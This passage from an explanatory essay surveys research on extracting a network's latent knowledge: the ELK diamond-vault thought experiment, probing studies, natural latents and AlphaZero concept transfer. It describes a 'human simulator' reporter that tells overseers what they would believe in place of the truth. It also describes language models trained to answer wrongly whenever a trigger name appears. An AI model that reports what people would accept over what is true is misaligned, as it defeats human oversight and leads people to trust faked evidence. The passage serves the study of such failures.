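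Physicists already had all the concepts in these examples. The studies therefore show that a network can develop a substitute for a scientific concept without being given that concept, but not that any network has found a new one. Boge argues that networks are likely to find new concepts. He accepts that methods for examining networks may help, but expects them to help less when a network's success depends on many new concepts at once.

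*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) suggests basing a network's design on a theory of its subject, which indirectly gives the network an interpretation. This could help an observer understand the network in terms of the theory, but it wouldn't supply a concept that the theory lacks.

### The diamond in the vault

Sometimes people understand a question but can't tell whether the model's answer is right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next from a video of the vault and a planned series of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

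A plan can look good on video because the diamond is safe, or because someone has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so it contains information about the tampering. The problem is how to extract that information.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training might produce. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's activity and reports it. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

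| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond | An empty stand | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and clumsily covers the lens with a photograph | A photograph of the diamond | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture undetectably | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes | No |

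Both reporters answer every labelled case correctly, so training gives the translator no advantage. If people mislabel some cases, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

The two reporters are like plus and quus, except that an observer who knows how to add can rule out the original quus with one sum. Asking the reporter about the last case in the table is just as easy, but the observer can't tell which answer is right. More testing doesn't help if all the cases that would separate the reporters are ones that people can't label. (Reasoning shortcuts also leave the answers right and the concepts wrong, but there a person can usually look at the picture and correct the reading.)

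Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with clear answers. If a thief left half the diamond behind, it might be debatable whether the diamond was still in the vault, so they wouldn't count either answer as a failure. They count an answer as a failure only if it is unambiguously wrong and the predictor has the information to give a better one.

#### Better training data

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a training method that would work whatever form the predictor's knowledge takes, and rejects any proposal for which it can describe a plausible case of failure. The method must also need only a little more computation than training the system without it. Three of the report's proposals try to extend the range of cases that people can label.

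In the first, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that people could discover. The operator uses number 9, while a watcher thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the watcher will get this case wrong. A better simulator could check all 100 and pass, but it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

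The second proposal uses AI assistants to help people learn such facts. It could fail if training finds useful patterns much more efficiently than any process people can follow. The predictor could then have learned something that people and their assistants haven't had time to discover.

The third proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions, and have people adopt those changes. But the best predictive model may not include the concepts "diamond" or "thief". It might describe only atoms, or people might not recognise it as a description of the world. People who adopted it could predict the video but might no longer be able to say whether the diamond was in the vault.

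#### Penalties on the wrong reporter

Both reporters fit the data, so another approach is to change the training to penalise some property of the simulator. The table lists five versions.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only needs to find human concepts in the predictor | If the predictor tracks atoms, a rule for finding a diamond among them may be longer than a model of human reasoning |
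| Computing time | The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done | The training cases may be easy for a simulated human, while a huge predictor may take a long time to read |
| Using the last steps of the prediction | The translator can find the diamond before the predictor has worked out the video | If a thief fakes the picture first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
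| Working with many different predictors | The translator fits only one predictor, while the simulator only needs the video | A simulator can check which predictor it is connected to and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Inconsistency between similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only when people could notice it, so two nearly identical cases may get different answers | A more elaborate simulator can choose answers that pass every consistency check people can make |

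Christiano and colleagues consider the penalty on computing time more promising than the earlier proposals, because a clever choice of training cases might give the translator a lasting advantage. The counterexamples show that these methods are not guaranteed to work, but whether ordinary training would produce a simulator is an empirical question. Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that the worst case can be solved.

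#### Later work

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to search for truth inside a language model without labels. They look for a direction in the network's activity that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation, as truth does. But a person's beliefs usually do this too. Someone who believes the diamond is in the vault also rejects the claim that it isn't, so this consistency can't distinguish the translator from the simulator.

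Alex Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained language models to give wrong answers, including wrong sums, whenever the name Bob appeared in the question. Probes trained on questions without the name could usually still read the right answer from the model's activity when the name was present. This is encouraging because the models' activity contained the truth even when their outputs didn't. But the researchers could check that the probes had found the right answers only because they already knew them, and nobody could do the same for undetectable tampering.

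The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and his co-authors wrote their report, has since considered looking for unusual causes of a model's predictions. Suppose an observer can explain that the predicted video normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If that explanation doesn't account for the video in a new case, the observer can treat the case as suspicious without knowing what the thief did. This depends on the heuristic explanations described earlier, which the organisation can't yet produce for realistic networks. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the research group's introduction to its own work on the problem, says there is no surefire way to find out what a trained model believes.

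### Natural latents

The counterexample in which the best model doesn't contain the concept "diamond" would be less worrying if every good model of the world had to contain certain concepts in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which some concepts must be present. A latent variable is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations. Temperature is an example for someone who sees only the motion of molecules.

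Let X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> be two parts of a system, such as two well-separated regions of gas in a closed container. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** The parts are independent once we know Λ, so P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** We can recover Λ from either part alone, so Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) for some functions f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>.

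Temperature approximately meets both conditions once the gas has reached equilibrium. We can measure it in either region and get nearly the same result. Once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about one region from the exact positions of the molecules in the other.

#### The translation theorem

Suppose a person and an AI system make the same predictions about X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. The person uses a concept Λ that is a natural latent, and the AI system uses some other variable M, which could be anything that satisfies mediation. By the theorem, M determines Λ, so some function translates the system's variable into the person's concept.

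When the conditions hold exactly, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given M, so f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) and f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) are too. Both equal Λ, so they always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if both are constant, so Λ is constant given M.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. If Λ satisfies mediation but not redundancy, the guarantee fails, because the AI system might use X<sub>1</sub> as its variable. X<sub>1</sub> always satisfies mediation, since once we know X<sub>1</sub>, we can learn nothing more about it from X<sub>2</sub>. The same is true of X<sub>2</sub>. Λ must therefore be recoverable from each part alone to be translatable from any variable the system might use.

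A system that predicted the gas perfectly would therefore contain enough information to determine the temperature, even if it had no explicit notion of temperature. If "the diamond is in the vault" were a natural latent, a predictor that met the assumptions would also have to contain enough information to determine whether the diamond was there. The theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, and an observer who looks for it with labelled examples may again end up with the human simulator. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

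#### What the theorem needs

The theorem requires the person and the system to make the same predictions about the two parts. A smart Hans is interesting because it predicts some things better than people do, and the theorem doesn't apply in those cases. The theorem can still apply to other parts of the world where the person and the system agree.

They also need to divide the world into parts in the same way, and their choice of parts affects how strong a guarantee they get. The bias of a die is approximately a natural latent over 1,000 rolls, but a single roll gives little information about it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore get a much better guarantee by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

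The system's variable must fully explain how the two parts are related. For a trained network, an observer would first have to find internal variables that do this, and would again face the difficulties of interpreting internal activity.

Natural latents also don't always exist. For example, the heights of a mother and her adult daughter are correlated. If every combination of heights is possible, any variable we could recover from either height alone must have the same value for every combination. A variable that never changes can't explain the correlation, so there is no exact natural latent in this case.

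The theorem allows for approximate mediation and redundancy, but measures the errors as averages. In one example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results nearly always agree. The uncertainty about one result given the other batch averages 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from almost fair coins, for which it is close to a full bit.

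The average error can therefore be small even when redundancy fails completely in a few cases, as in random testing. Suppose a camera and a scale under the diamond each give a false impression once in a million cases. Redundancy then holds to within about 0.00002 bits, but the cases where it fails include the successful thefts.

Researchers also disagree about how many useful concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different minds tend to form similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations. Christiano and colleagues were less confident, and worried most about "messy" mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the parts of a network's model as abstractions. Boge describes evidence that some networks classify pictures in very different ways from people.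 In a well-known example, adding noise that people can't see made a network classify a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. The theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because someone still has to show which concepts meet its conditions.

### Teaching grandmasters

People can sometimes learn a concept from examples before anyone can put it into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. PNAS published a later version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

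The researchers represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they looked for a direction that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from weaker lines it had considered. Unlike training a probe, this doesn't require anyone to label positions with the concept, because AlphaZero's choices serve as the labels.

They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker network on examples of it and checked whether that network then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. They counted a concept as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

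Four grandmasters first attempted puzzles based on the concepts without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table gives the scores from the 2023 version. The numbers in the last column are inferred from the percentages, which fit tests of 12 or 16 puzzles.

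| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| Second | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| Third | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, but this is weak evidence that grandmasters in general would. If teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve in one of every 16 such studies on average. The first player's result is more striking, because all five of that player's correct answers came in the second test. If they had fallen at random among the 24 puzzles, this would happen about once in 54 tries. With four players, though, the chance of at least one result this extreme is about 7%.

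The sample is less of a problem for the claim that a concept can pass from a network to a person, since one clear success would show it. But other reasons for the improvement are hard to rule out, because Schut and colleagues compared the players with their own earlier scores, not with grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to puzzles in which the best move looks odd. A comparison group could separate these effects from learning the concept.

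Even a large improvement wouldn't prove that the players had learned AlphaZero's concept, because a different idea might lead to the same moves in the test positions. The researchers also kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples, which limits what the result can show about a smart Hans. A network's most useful concepts could be among those they rejected.

In chess, the observer can also independently check whether the lessons were good, because players can try the new ideas in games and see whether they win more often. In the vault, people who learned from the reporter's answers would have no such check. If the reporter were a human simulator, they would learn to trust the faked picture.
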